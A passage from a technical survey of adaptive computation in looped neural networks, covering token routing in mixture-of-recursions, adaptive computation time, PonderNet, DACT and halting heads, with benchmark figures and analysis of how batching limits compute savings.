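With three iterations and equal training compute, expert-choice routing averaged 42.6% on six benchmarks, against 40.0% for token-choice routing. Token-choice also did worse than a looped model without routing, which ran every token three times and scored 41.5%. *MoR4Rec* (2026) still uses token-choice routing for recommendation, where each "token" is an item from a user's history.

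The router's choices do not follow difficulty in any simple way. In Bae and colleagues' printed example, content-rich tokens such as "People" and "Drugs" get three iterations, function words and punctuation get two, and words of middling importance get one. Learned selection still beat random selection in a separate comparison of router designs, with an average score of 40.1% against 39.1%.

The design also needs a rule for the keys and values of tokens that stop early, and Bae and colleagues tested two:

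- Recursion-wise caching stores keys and values at each iteration only for the tokens that run it, and attention at that iteration sees only those tokens. With three iterations, the cache takes two-thirds of the memory of an ordinary transformer's.
- Recursive sharing stores every token's keys and values at the first iteration and reuses them in later ones. Memory falls to one-third, and every token stays visible throughout, but later iterations read vectors made for the first. The model must also still read as much cached data as an ordinary transformer, which slows generation.

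With expert-choice routing, sharing lowered the average score from 42.6% to 41.9%.

Because every iteration uses the same weights, a server can process tokens at different iterations in a single batch and fill each freed slot with new work. With this batching, a four-iteration model generated text up to 2.06 times as fast as an ordinary model. The timing excluded storing and updating keys and values, so the real gain is probably smaller.

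### Results by model size

The main result is for a routed two-iteration model with 167 million parameters outside its vocabulary tables, which scored 43.1%, against 42.3% for an ordinary transformer with 315 million. Part of the gain came from looping without routing, since a two-iteration model that ran every token twice scored 42.6%. The routed model was also trained on more text, 27 billion tokens against 20 billion, because it used less compute on each token. When both were trained on 20 billion tokens, the routed model scored 42.9% and used 25% less training compute.

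For the comparison across sizes, Bae and colleagues allowed three iterations, which left the routed models with roughly a third of the ordinary models' parameters. Each cell gives the loss of the ordinary transformer, then that of mixture-of-recursions:

| Size of ordinary model | $2\times10^{18}$ operations | $5\times10^{18}$ | $16.5\times10^{18}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 135M | 3.09, 3.11 | 2.95, 3.02 | 2.84, 2.95 |
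| 360M | 3.38, 3.10 | 3.01, 2.92 | 2.78, 2.79 |
| 730M | 3.72, 3.33 | 3.08, 3.01 | 2.70, 2.74 |
| 1.7B | 5.13, 4.12 | 3.69, 3.29 | 2.87, 2.83 |

At the smallest size, the ordinary transformer had lower loss than mixture-of-recursions at every budget, probably because the shared core was too small. At larger sizes, mixture-of-recursions had lower loss on the two smaller budgets. At the largest budget, the ordinary transformer had lower loss at every size except 1.7B.

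The widest gaps come from large models with very little training. On the smallest budget, the ordinary 1.7B model saw only 0.6 billion tokens, and nobody would choose so large a model for that budget. Comparing the best model of each kind at each budget is fairer. The ordinary transformer then has the lower loss at the smallest budget (3.09 against 3.10) and the largest (2.70 against 2.74), while mixture-of-recursions has the lower loss at the middle one (2.92 against 2.95). The clearer benefit is therefore memory, because at the largest budget the best routed model in the table has 252 million parameters outside its vocabulary embeddings and the best ordinary one has 654 million. Bae and colleagues trained no models larger than 1.7B.

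### A budget fixed in advance

In both methods, the designer sets how much computation a text receives, and the model only distributes it among tokens. Raposo and colleagues describe total compute as "user defined". Wu, Heo and Tan (2026), in *Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?*, likewise describe both methods as routing with a budget fixed at training. Under top-$k$ selection, a routed block with a capacity of 256 processes 256 tokens whether the text is a nursery rhyme or a proof, so one token gets more computation only if another gets less. Raposo and colleagues' preliminary analysis suggests that tokens pass through more blocks where the model's next-word prediction is less certain, but a text full of such tokens gets no extra compute.

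The quota is slightly looser during generation because the model applies a threshold to one token at a time, so a hard passage could send more than 12.5% of its tokens through a block. But the threshold comes from training on a fixed quota, and even a token that every router admits runs through only the full stack, or the maximum number of iterations.

A designer could instead let the model decide how much computation to use in total. *Learning to Skip the Middle Layers of Transformers* (Lawson and Aitchison, 2025) tested this on a 12-layer model trained on about 10 billion tokens. Each layer in the first half could add to a token's running total, and once the total reached 1, the token skipped the remaining middle layers. With only the usual prediction loss, the model used almost all of its layers, because that loss doesn't penalize computation. Lawson and Aitchison then added a penalty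 that pushed the gates controlling the skipping towards chosen average values. The model skipped more, but it did no better than ordinary models with fewer layers. The experiment was small and tested only one way of skipping.

Raising the budget after training is also difficult. In Bae and colleagues' expert-choice models, the scores of selected tokens cluster near 1 and the other scores near 0, so moving the threshold barely changes which tokens are selected. Bae and colleagues list this as a limitation. They also report that predictions improve with each iteration in models built for two, three or four iterations, which they call test-time scaling. This shows that the trained iterations are useful, but open-ended search would require gains from iterations beyond the trained maximum.

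## Learned halting: adaptive computation time and PonderNet

Learned halting lets the network set its own number of iterations. After each iteration, a small trained component outputs a probability of stopping, and a rule based on these probabilities determines when the loop ends. A hard input can then receive more computation without reducing the amount other tokens receive. Most later designs borrow from adaptive computation time (ACT), published in 2016, and PonderNet, published in 2021.

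### Adaptive computation time

An ordinary recurrent network updates its hidden state once per input. *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Graves, 2016) introduced adaptive computation time (ACT), in which the network can update its state several times before it reads the next input. All updates use the same weights, and an extra input bit marks the first one to distinguish a new input from another pass over the old one.

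For a single input, let $s_n$ be the state after update $n$ and $y_n$ the output the network would give at that point. A halting unit turns the state into a number between 0 and 1,

$$h_n=\sigma(W_h s_n+b_h),$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function and $W_h$ and $b_h$ are learned. The network keeps a running sum of these values and stops at the first update $N$ where the sum reaches a threshold just below 1:

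$$N=\min\Big\{n:\ \sum_{j=1}^{n}h_j\ge 1-\epsilon\Big\}.$$

Graves set $\epsilon$ to 0.01. A sigmoid never quite reaches 1, so without this margin every input would need at least two updates.

Each update before the last gets its halting value as a weight, and the last gets the remainder $R$, which is whatever the earlier ones left over. The weights therefore add up to one, and the network outputs a weighted average:

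$$R=1-\sum_{n=1}^{N-1}h_n,\qquad y=\sum_{n=1}^{N-1}h_n y_n+R\,y_N .$$

It averages the states in the same way and carries the result forward to the next input.

Suppose the halting values are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7. The running sum goes from 0.1 to 0.4 to 1.1, which passes the threshold of 0.99, so the network stops after three updates. The remainder is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, and the output is $0.1y_1+0.3y_2+0.6y_3$.

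Averaging avoids random sampling, which would make the gradients noisy, but it assumes that a blend of two hidden states is also a meaningful state. Graves considered this a mild assumption, partly because the weight tends to concentrate on a single update as training converges.

### The ponder cost and its gradient

If computation is free, the network tends to run for as long as it can. ACT therefore adds a ponder cost to the training loss. For each input the cost is $\rho=N+R$, and the full loss is

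$$\hat L=L+\tau\sum_t \rho_t,$$

where $L$ is the prediction loss, $t$ runs over the inputs and $\tau$ is the penalty weight. In the example the ponder cost is 3 + 0.6 = 3.6.

The formula includes the remainder because the step count has no useful gradient. $N$ is a whole number, so a slight change in the halting values usually leaves it unchanged and otherwise makes it jump. While $N$ stays the same, the remainder changes smoothly. If the first halting value in the example rises from 0.1 towards 0.69, the remainder shrinks and the cost falls from 3.6 to about 3.01. At 0.69 the first two values add up to 0.99, so the network stops after two updates, the remainder becomes 0.31, and the cost drops to 2.31. *Probabilistic Adaptive Computation Time* (2017) plots a similar discontinuity. Graves ignored the jumps in training, treating $N$ as a constant and reducing $R$ everywhere.

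The resulting gradient shows how the penalty works. For any update before the last,

$$\frac{\partial \hat L}{\partial h_n}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial y}\,(y_n-y_N)+\frac{\partial L}{\partial s}\,(s_n-s_N)-\tau .$$

Raising $h_n$ moves weight from the last update to update $n$, so the first two terms compare what those two updates produced. The third term is constant and favours stopping sooner. Later updates are worthwhile only if they reduce the loss enough to offset $\tau$. The value of $\tau$ therefore largely determines how long the network runs, and nothing in the task indicates how to choose it. Graves calls this sensitivity a weakness of the method. In one of his tasks, high penalties cut the network to a single update, which made it identical to a network without ACT. Low penalties produced accurate networks, but their running times varied widely between training runs.

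### Graves's experiments

Graves tested ACT on four synthetic tasks and on Wikipedia text, training 20 networks at each penalty weight. The cap was 100 updates per input for most tasks, and trained networks settled far below it. Three of the synthetic tasks gave these error rates:

| Task | Without ACT | With ACT |
|---|---|---|
| Parity: is the number of ones in a 64-element vector odd? | almost 40% | below 5%, for penalties up to 0.03 |
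| Logic: apply up to ten logic gates in sequence | about 20% | almost 0%, for penalties up to 0.01 |
| Sorting 2 to 15 numbers | about 12% | about 6%, at the best penalty |

On parity, where guessing gives 50% error, the network receives the whole vector at once and must process it internally. At intermediate penalties, its update count grew roughly in line with the number of bits. In the fourth task, adding numbers of up to five digits, ACT networks made no errors at any penalty tried, and those using the least computation needed about one extra update per extra digit, as in long addition. On sorting, the best networks used about nine times as much computation to achieve their gains. The number of updates did not always match the difficulty of the problem, and some networks used more than ten updates on a single logic gate.

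The networks without ACT made only one update per input, so the comparison shows that extra updates help, but not how much of the gain comes from choosing their number for each input. The test problems also covered the same range of difficulty as the training problems, so the results do not show whether a network would run longer, and succeed, on harder ones.

In the Wikipedia test, a larger network predicted text one character at a time. ACT hardly changed the error and added few updates, but it added them in a consistent pattern, with some at spaces between words and more at commas and full stops. Graves suggested that the network used them to prepare for the next word or clause. A confidence-based early exit would stop quickly at a comma, because the next character is nearly always a space and therefore easy to predict. Conversely, the network used no extra updates on a string of random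 ID digits, where its predictions were uncertain but more computation could not have improved them.

*Learning When to Halt With Adaptive Computation Time*, a set of slides by Graves, Vinyals and colleagues, recommends learned halting for "algorithmic / planning type problems", such as finding a path. The 2016 tasks were all algorithmic, and none involved planning.

### Per-position halting in the Universal Transformer

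Dehghani and colleagues moved ACT from the recurrent network to their looped Universal Transformer. If $H^{t}$ holds the vectors of all positions after iteration $t$, each iteration computes

$$A^t=\text{LN}\big(H^{t-1}+P^t+\text{SelfAttention}(H^{t-1}+P^t)\big),\qquad H^t=\text{LN}\big(A^t+\text{Transition}(A^t)\big).$$

LN is layer normalisation, which rescales each vector, and the transition replaces the usual feed-forward network. $P^t$ adds signals for the position and the iteration number, so the block can behave somewhat differently at each iteration even though its weights stay the same.

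In the version with halting, every position has its own halting values and running sum. When a position stops, the model copies its vector forward unchanged, and positions still running can attend to it. The process ends when all positions have stopped or the model reaches its iteration limit. The published code still applies the block to every position until then, so stopping early changes a position's result without reducing computation. The code also mixes each new vector into a running result that starts at zero, rather than using Graves's average. Weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 therefore become 0.028, 0.12 and 0.6, which favours the last iteration.

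Dehghani and colleagues compared this version with one that ran a fixed number of iterations:

| Task and measure | Fixed iterations | With halting |
|---|---|---|
| bAbI story questions, 10,000 training examples per task, error | 0.47% | 0.29% |
| The same with 1,000 examples, error | 8.50% | 7.78% |
| Subject–verb agreement with five misleading nouns in between, accuracy | 89.2% | 90.7% |
| LAMBADA, perplexity (lower is better) | 319 | 142 |

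The bAbI figures come from the best of ten training runs, chosen on validation data. Across all ten runs, the halting model's mean error on the larger set was 1.12%, with a spread of 1.62, so a difference of 0.18 points between best runs is weak evidence that either model is better.

LAMBADA provides better evidence. The task is to predict the last word of a passage, where the right word depends on several earlier sentences. The halting model averaged 8.2 iterations and the fixed model used six, so Dehghani and colleagues also trained fixed models with eight and nine. Their perplexities, 202 and 239, were still much worse than the halting model's. This control, which Graves's experiments lacked, suggests that varying the number of iterations helped beyond the effect of using more of them. Dehghani and colleagues think that halting may act as a regulariser, because it encourages the model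 to use few iterations on some words. Accuracy improved much less than perplexity, from 17% or 18% in the fixed models to 19% in the halting model.

Halting slightly worsened English–German translation. Without it, a Universal Transformer scored 28.9 BLEU (a measure of overlap with reference translations), while a standard transformer of the same size scored 28.0.

The looped design also handled inputs longer than those in training better than a standard transformer did. After training on strings of 40 digits, the Universal Transformer copied 91% of the characters correctly in strings of 400, compared with 53% for the standard model. But it copied only 35% of the strings without error and got only 2% of 400-digit additions entirely right. The paper also claims that the design is theoretically Turing-complete given enough memory, but the trained model did not learn a general procedure even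 for addition.

### PonderNet's stopping distribution

Banino, Balaguer and Blundell (2021), in *PonderNet*, kept the repeated step and the halting unit but changed what the halting value means. In ACT, a value of 0.3 gives an iteration 30% of the total weight. In PonderNet it means a 30% chance of stopping at that iteration if the network has not stopped before. With $\lambda_n$ as this conditional probability, the overall probability of stopping at iteration $n$ is

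$$p_n=\lambda_n\prod_{j=1}^{n-1}(1-\lambda_j).$$

The same three halting values now lead to a different result:

| Iteration | Halting value | ACT weight | PonderNet stopping probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.441 |
| Later | – | 0 | 0.189 |

ACT always runs three iterations on this input and returns the same blend. PonderNet draws a random number at each iteration to decide whether to stop, and returns the prediction from the iteration where it stops. In 10% of runs on this input it stops after one iteration, and in about 19% it runs more than three.

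If the cap is three iterations, the network can add the leftover 0.189 to the last iteration's probability, raising it to 0.63, or divide all three probabilities by their sum. In training, PonderNet instead runs until the probability of having stopped exceeds 95%. After three iterations that probability is only 81.1%, so the network would run a fourth. If the fourth halting value were 0.8, the total would reach 96.2% and training would use four iterations. Training includes iterations that the network would often skip at inference.

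### The expected loss and the geometric prior

PonderNet's training loss scores the prediction at every iteration and weights each score by the probability of stopping there:

$$L=\sum_{n=1}^{N}p_n\,\ell(y,\hat y_n)+\beta\,\text{KL}\big(p\,\|\,p_G(\lambda_p)\big).$$

Here $y$ is the correct answer, $\hat y_n$ the prediction at iteration $n$ and $\ell$ the prediction loss. ACT averages the predictions and then scores the average. Suppose the correct answer is 1, and two equally weighted iterations predict 0 and 2. Their average is 1, so ACT has zero squared error even though both predictions are wrong. PonderNet scores each prediction as a final answer and then averages the losses, so its expected loss is 1.

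The second term replaces the ponder cost. It compares the network's stopping distribution $p$ with a geometric prior, the distribution that results from a constant chance $\lambda_p$ of stopping at each iteration:

$$p_G(n)=\lambda_p(1-\lambda_p)^{n-1},\qquad \text{KL}(p\,\|\,p_G)=\sum_{n=1}^{N}p_n\log\frac{p_n}{p_G(n)}.$$

Training cuts the prior off at $N$. The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions match and grows as they move apart, and $\beta$ sets its weight in the loss. A prior with $\lambda_p=0.2$ has a mean of 1/0.2 = 5 iterations, so it discourages both stopping much earlier and running much longer, whereas ACT's penalty only pushes towards fewer iterations. The prior also gives every iteration some probability, which encourages the network to try stopping at different points. $\lambda_p$ is easier to choose than ACT's $\tau$, since $1/\lambda_p$ is a guess at the number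 of iterations needed.

Graves had already tried conditional probabilities, penalising the expected number of updates but keeping the weighted average and the running sum. He reports in a footnote that the networks learned to avoid the penalty. A network could set its first halting value just below the threshold, hold the next ones at zero and then stop with a larger one. With values of 0.98, eight zeros and 0.5, it would run ten updates while the expected number was only 1.08. The tenth output would have a weight of about 0.01, but the network made its last vectors large enough to dominate the average. PonderNet's loss prevents this because it never averages the predictions. With a 98% chance of stopping at the first iteration, nearly all the loss would come from the first prediction, however large the later vectors were.

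PonderNet's loss makes several halting modules harder to combine. Training must cover every combination of the modules' possible stopping points, so the computation grows exponentially with the number of modules, whereas with ACT it grows linearly. Banino and colleagues suggest halting once for the whole input rather than separately for each token, as the Universal Transformer does.

### Parity beyond the training range

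Banino and colleagues first repeated Graves's parity task with a small recurrent network and a cap of 20 iterations. PonderNet was more accurate than ACT and used fewer iterations. It learned the task with every prior they tried except the one with $\lambda_p=0.9$, which has a mean of barely more than one iteration. When they set the prior mean to ten iterations, the network still settled at about three.

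The extrapolation test used vectors of 96 elements. Training examples had between 1 and 48 non-zero elements, and test examples had between 49 and 96. PonderNet was almost perfectly accurate on the test examples, while ACT stayed at chance. PonderNet's average number of iterations also rose, from about three in the first experiment to five.

The ACT baseline may have been weaker than it needed to be. Banino and colleagues report that ACT learned the original parity task at only a few of the penalties they tried, which were zero and values between 0.0002 and 0.02. Graves had reported a mean error below 5% for penalties of 0.03 and below. The two experiments used networks of the same size but different learning rates, and Banino and colleagues capped updates at 20, while Graves allowed 100. The comparison is therefore weaker evidence about the two algorithms than the gap in the results suggests.

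PonderNet's result is the best evidence among these early experiments for the first test of open-ended search. The network solved problems harder than any in training, and it spent more iterations on them. The evidence is incomplete because Banino and colleagues did not force the network to stop at three iterations to see whether it needed the other two. Five iterations were also probably within the range the network ran in training, so the test shows good use of familiar depth more than extrapolation to new depths. Parity also requires no search, just as column addition doesn't.

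### Questions and chained associations

Banino and colleagues report that a transformer with PonderNet solved all 20 bAbI tasks with an average error of 0.15%, compared with 0.29% for the Universal Transformer. The Universal Transformer's figure is from its best run, while PonderNet's is an average over its five best hyperparameter settings, so neither shows the error of a typical training run. The paper also reports 1,658 steps for PonderNet and 10,161 for the Universal Transformer. This suggests a large saving, but the totals are hard to compare because one method halts the whole input at once and the other halts each position separately.

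The third experiment tested whether the network could connect separate facts. Its memory contained pairs of images, such as A with B and B with C. Given A, the network had to choose C over an image from a different chain, although A and C had never appeared together. PonderNet chose correctly 97.9% of the time, compared with 85.6% for a Universal Transformer and 98.3% for MEMO, a network designed for this task. The Universal Transformer scored above 97% on pairs it had seen directly, almost as well as the others, so its difficulty was in connecting them. PonderNet's advantage over the Universal Transformer fits the idea that adaptive depth helps with chained lookups, which need no search.

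### Differentiable and spatial variants

Other researchers kept ACT's averaging but changed where or how the network stops. *Spatially Adaptive Computation Time for Residual Networks* (2016) applied ACT to image networks whose layers have separate weights. Each layer in a block adds to a running sum, and the network skips the rest of the block once the sum reaches one. This resembles early exit, except that the network stops within each block and the ponder cost trains the stopping rule.

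Eyzaguirre and Soto (2020), in *Differentiable Adaptive Computation Time for Visual Reasoning*, removed the threshold from training altogether. In their method, DACT, each step produces a prediction $y_n$ and an uncertainty $h_n$ between 0 and 1. The product of the uncertainties so far, $p_n=h_1h_2\cdots h_n$, limits how much later steps can change the answer:

$$a_n=p_{n-1}\,y_n+(1-p_{n-1})\,a_{n-1},$$

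where $a_n$ is the accumulated answer and $p_0=1$. The ponder cost is the sum of all the $p_n$, which has no jumps. Training always runs every step. At test time, the network stops once the remaining $d$ steps cannot change which answer is in the lead:

$$\Pr(\text{top})\,(1-p_n)^d\ \ge\ \Pr(\text{runner-up})+d\,p_n .$$

For example, suppose the top answer has probability 0.7, the runner-up has 0.2, and four steps remain. With $p_n=0.05$, the left side is 0.57 and the right side is 0.40, so the network stops. With $p_n=0.1$, the values are 0.46 and 0.60, so it continues.

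Eyzaguirre and Soto added DACT to MAC, a network that answers questions about pictures in a series of steps, usually 12. On CLEVR, a set of computer-generated scenes, ACT's step count did not respond to its penalty. Even with the penalty at zero, ACT averaged only 3.2 steps, with 95.8% accuracy. DACT used fewer steps as its penalty rose and more steps on harder kinds of question. With a maximum of 15 steps it reached 98.72%, compared with 98.6% for the best MAC without halting, so DACT's main benefit was reducing computation. On GQA, which uses real photographs, MAC gained nothing from more than two steps. DACT's step count still varied with the penalty, but it was slightly less accurate than MAC with a fixed number of steps.

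### Halting in language models of 2025 and 2026

Later models have kept the repeated block more consistently than learned halting. *Universal Transformers Need Memory* (2026) reports that descendants of the Universal Transformer have tended to drop ACT, and cites a 2021 implementation with shared layer weights and no halting. It also reports renewed interest in 2025 and 2026 in combining a shared block with adaptive halting and a memory that persists between iterations.

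Some large looped language models are first trained to loop a fixed number of times and learn when to halt only later, if at all. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LT2*, fix the number of iterations throughout pre-training, following the recipe of Ouro, an earlier looped model that did the same. Their 1.3-billion-parameter models run four iterations. They regard mixture-of-recursions as the work closest in spirit to ACT, though it works with a preset budget.

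*LT2* also uses a method similar to PonderNet's scoring of the prediction at every iteration. To convert Ouro into a model with more efficient attention, Deng and colleagues trained the new model to match Ouro's output after each iteration. They weighted all iterations equally for the first half of this stage and counted only the last iteration for the second half. They found that supervising every iteration gave a more stable training signal than supervising only the last. These weights follow a preset schedule, whereas PonderNet's come from the network's own stopping probabilities.

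The Sparse Universal Transformer (2023), which combines a looped block with mixture-of-experts layers, keeps conditional halting more directly. *Investigating Recurrent Transformers with Dynamic Halt* (2024) traces that model's stopping rule to PonderNet and uses a version of it as a baseline. In *Learning to Ponder* (2025), a small controller with two hidden layers decides when to stop. Each pondering step adds a steering vector, a learned direction, to the hidden state instead of repeating a block of layers. Pondering continues until the controller's confidence is high enough or the computing budget runs out.

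## Whether halting heads save compute

A halting head outputs only probabilities. An exit rule must turn them into a stopping point for each token, and the hardware must then run the tokens, usually many at once. Wu and colleagues measured how much of the predicted saving survives each stage. They trained looped language models of 140 million to 1.3 billion parameters from scratch, with a cap of eight iterations, and recorded three numbers:

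- Expected steps are the average number of iterations that the head's probabilities imply.
- Realized steps are the average number that tokens run under the exit rule.
- The batched cost is the number of iterations the hardware runs when it processes several tokens together.

Work on looped models commonly reports only an average per token.

### Expected and realized steps

The first set of heads gave each iteration $t$ a stopping probability $p_t$, as in PonderNet, but training blended the hidden states $h_t$, much as ACT does:

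$$\bar h=\sum_{t=1}^{8}p_t h_t .$$

The model predicted the next token from $\bar h$, and the loss scored only that prediction. A weak penalty also pulled the probabilities towards a geometric prior with a mean of about three iterations. Wu and colleagues call this the mixture loss. After training, the heads' stopping probabilities gave an expected 3.6 to 3.8 iterations per token. Tokens ran for 7.6 to 7.9 iterations under the standard exit rule, which stops a token once the running total of its stopping probabilities reaches a threshold, here 90%.

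One cause of the gap is that the rule stops at a percentile of the distribution and not at its mean. Take an invented token:

| Iteration | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping probability | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Running total | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 1.00 |

The token's mean halting iteration is 3.1, but its cumulative halting probability is only 0.85 after the seventh iteration, so it runs all eight. Any token with more than 10% of its halting probability on the last iteration also runs all eight.

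A threshold of 70% would stop this token after three iterations, but the prediction would suffer. Mixture training scored only a blend of all eight states, so the model never learned to predict from what is available at iteration three. In the 370M model, a 50% threshold cut the realized steps to 3.0 and raised the loss to 1.276 bits per byte (BPB, where lower is better). At the same depth, a sampled-depth baseline of the same size scored 1.108. This baseline has no halting head. It trains with random numbers of iterations and then runs whatever fixed number an operator chooses. The gap between the two is 0.168 BPB, compared with 0.24 BPB between the smallest and largest models in the study. The mixture-trained models could save only about one iteration before the baseline overtook them.

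Other exit rules did not help. PonderNet's random stopping makes realized steps equal expected steps, but its models scored 0.20 to 0.23 bits per byte worse than the baseline. ACT was hard to tune, as Graves had found. Of seven ponder penalties, the two smallest ran nearly every token to the iteration cap, and the three largest stopped every token after one iteration. Even with the two in between, ACT lost its advantage over the baseline once it saved about 1.5 iterations.

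### Scoring every iteration

The repair starts with PonderNet's per-step loss, which scores each iteration's prediction separately. Training with this loss made single states usable. Predicting from the eighth state alone instead of the blend had raised BPB by 0.17 to 0.20 in the mixture-trained models, but it caused no increase with the per-step loss.

Tokens still did not stop early. Because the head's probabilities weight the losses, training mostly improves the iterations to which the head already gives high probability, and the head then gives them even more. In one 140M run, expected steps rose from about 3.0 to 5.6 during training, well past the prior's mean. Wu and colleagues broke this feedback loop by making the prior ten times stronger. The stronger prior lowered the loss by 0.39 BPB at 140M and 0.27 BPB at 370M when every token was forced to stop after one iteration, but it did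 not help the mixture-trained models.

With the per-step loss, the strong prior and a 30% threshold, the models ran about three iterations per token and beat the baseline at that depth by about 0.02 BPB. The expected step count, at 4.0 to 4.3, now overestimated the number of iterations actually run.

This lead could have come from the head giving extra iterations to the right tokens, or only from training that made the model good at low depth. To separate the two, Wu and colleagues kept the iteration counts the exit rule had chosen and reassigned them to tokens at random. In the 140M model, the loss rose from 1.2202 to 1.2285 BPB, so good allocation accounted for about two-fifths of the lead. Part of the remainder arose because the baseline had rarely trained at three iterations or fewer. Against a baseline retrained for shallower depths, the lead shrank to about a third, and most of what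 was left came from allocation.

The tokens that received the most iterations were not the ones that benefited most from them. At 140M, the hardest fifth of tokens, those the model predicted worst, received the most iterations, averaging 3.5, while the easiest fifth averaged 2.3. But extra depth helped the middle fifth most, lowering its loss by 0.34 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), compared with 0.12 for the hardest fifth. Some tokens stay unpredictable however many iterations they receive, so a head that tracks difficulty wastes iterations on them.

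### Waiting for the deepest token

Suppose a server is writing four texts at once, and their next tokens need 2, 2, 3 and 8 iterations. The average is 15 / 4 = 3.75, less than half the cap of eight. But the server processes the four tokens in one pass, which ends only when the last token stops, so it runs eight iterations and saves no compute compared with having no halting head. The three tokens that stopped earlier keep their early predictions but stay in the pass and go on producing keys and values for later tokens, so quality holds up.

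Larger batches make a long wait more likely. If each token independently had a 5% chance of running all eight iterations, a batch of four would contain at least one such token 19% of the time, and a batch of 32 would contain one 81% of the time.

Wu and colleagues generated 32 sequences together with their repaired models and compared them with the baseline twice, first at the realized steps and then at the depth the passes reached:

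| Model size | Realized steps | Lead at that depth (BPB) | Iterations per pass | Lead at that depth (BPB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 140M | 3.13 | 0.0182 | 4.71 | 0.0004 |
| 370M | 2.84 | 0.0197 | 4.40 | 0.0010 |
| 770M | 2.76 | 0.0224 | 4.37 | 0.0030 |

Only the last lead in the final column is clearly larger than the noise. They estimate that it is equivalent to about 9% more throughput than the baseline at equal quality.

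In timings at 370M parameters, the halting model generated text 1.62 times as fast as the same model running eight iterations. It would have been 2.25 times as fast at a fixed depth equal to the number of steps it actually used. Halting saves even less time when the model reads a prompt, because all the prompt's tokens go through in one pass. With a 2,048-token prompt, the speed-up was 1.18×.

Removing stopped tokens from the batch before each iteration made generation slower, because an iteration over a few tokens takes about as long as one over 32. A better remedy is to fill each freed place with a token from another text, as Bae and colleagues do in mixture-of-recursions. Wu and colleagues did not test this, but they report that a 2026 method called continuous depth batching does it for existing looped models. Refilling removes the wait, but the saving is still limited by the number of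 steps tokens actually take.

Generating one text at a time also avoids the wait, but a token that stops early has no keys and values for the iterations it skipped. Without them, the repaired models fell 0.03 to 0.04 BPB behind the baseline. Reusing the token's keys and values from its last completed iteration restored nearly all of their lead. Similar copying had failed in CALM, where each layer has its own weights. A looped model uses the same weights at every iteration, though Wu and colleagues could not establish why reuse works. They note that AdaPonderLM, another looped model from 2026, uses the same method and reportedly needs about a tenth fewer iterations at comparable perplexity.

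### Separating the trajectory from the stopping rule

Popescu and colleagues trace the problem to the same feedback between the head and the training weights. They distinguish the trajectory, the sequence of hidden states the loop produces, from the rule that picks a stopping point on it. A jointly trained gate (their term for a halting head) affects both, so one cannot tell from a bad result which of them failed.

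They separated the two with small looped transformers trained on modular arithmetic expressions of up to ten operations, with a maximum of six iterations. Some models had no gate, and their training loss weighted the six predictions by fixed amounts, for example 0.30, 0.21, 0.15, 0.10, 0.07 and 0.17. After training, a simple rule stopped the loop once the gap between the scores of the top two answers was large enough. These models reached 95% accuracy with an average of 1.4 iterations and 99% with about 1.5. Models with a jointly trained linear gate and the same prior needed 2.8 iterations for 95% and never reached 98%. Those with a more complex gate needed 3.6 iterations for 95% and didn't reach 98% either.

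Popescu and colleagues then froze trained models and fitted new gates to them. A new gate worked well on a model trained with fixed weights, though simple confidence rules remained competitive. On a model trained jointly with a gate, a new gate did no better than the old one, so the weakness lay in the model's hidden states. This fits the repair that Wu and colleagues found, which was to use a strong prior. The prior holds the head's probabilities close to a fixed distribution, which brings the loss closer to fixed weighting. When the prior was made stronger still, their head gave almost every token the same depth.

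In one arithmetic model, a confidence rule cut the average number of iterations from 6 to 1.26 with no loss of accuracy, but the model ran only 1.36 times as fast. A rule based on how far the hidden state moved stopped late and made the model slower than it was when it ran all six iterations.

The arithmetic models are also relevant to the first test for open-ended search. They stayed uncertain for more iterations on expressions with more than ten operations, so a halting rule based on confidence would let them run longer. But Popescu and colleagues present this only as a property of the hidden states and warn that accuracy may fall beyond the training range, so this result does not show that the models pass the test.

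### Ouro's exit gate

Ouro, a released looped language model with a cap of four iterations, provides a test at larger scale. As Popescu and colleagues describe it, training had two stages. The layers and the gate first trained together on the per-step loss, with a term that pulled the stopping probabilities towards an equal split over the four iterations. The developers then froze the layers and trained only the gate. For each token they measured how much iteration $t$ reduced the loss,

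$$I^{(t)}=\max\big(0,\ L^{(t-1)}-L^{(t)}\big),$$

and turned the result into a target for whether to continue. The second stage therefore trains the gate on the benefit of another iteration and not on difficulty.

Wu and colleagues found that the gate of the 2.6-billion-parameter model makes good choices. They set its threshold very low, at 5%, so that tokens stopped early, and grouped the tokens by the stopping point the gate chose. They then measured the average loss, in nats, with every token forced to stop at each depth:

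| Gate's choice | Share of tokens | Loss after 1 iteration | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.5% | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 30.6% | 4.02 | 2.35 | 2.31 | 2.30 |
| 3 | 38.8% | 7.21 | 4.94 | 3.38 | 3.33 |
| 4 | 12.1% | 8.34 | 7.40 | 5.08 | 3.94 |

For tokens stopped after two or three iterations, the last iteration reduced the loss by more than 1.5 nats, and one more would have reduced it by less than 0.05 nats. Choosing depth without regard to the token, while keeping the same average depth, would have raised the loss by 0.30 bits per byte.

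Batching still removed most of the benefit. At a 50% threshold, which preserved the model's quality, tokens averaged 3.55 of the four iterations, a saving of about 11%, but a pass over 32 tokens averaged 3.96, a saving of 1%. At the 5% threshold, the averages were 2.44 iterations per token and 3.61 per 32-token pass.

Popescu and colleagues compared Ouro's gate with simple stopping rules on six benchmarks and two model sizes, using separate validation data to choose the best simple rule for each of the twelve cases. That rule was more accurate than the gate in five cases, used fewer iterations in seven and did both in three. Many differences were a fraction of a point from a single run, so neither approach is clearly better. They also report that the smaller Ouro model runs 1.24× to 1.58× faster with the gate than when it runs all four iterations. These times fall almost exactly in line with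 the average number of iterations, which would not happen if tokens had to wait for the deepest one in a batch. The results therefore don't show that the gate saves time on a busy server, where tokens are processed in batches.

### Training the decision to continue

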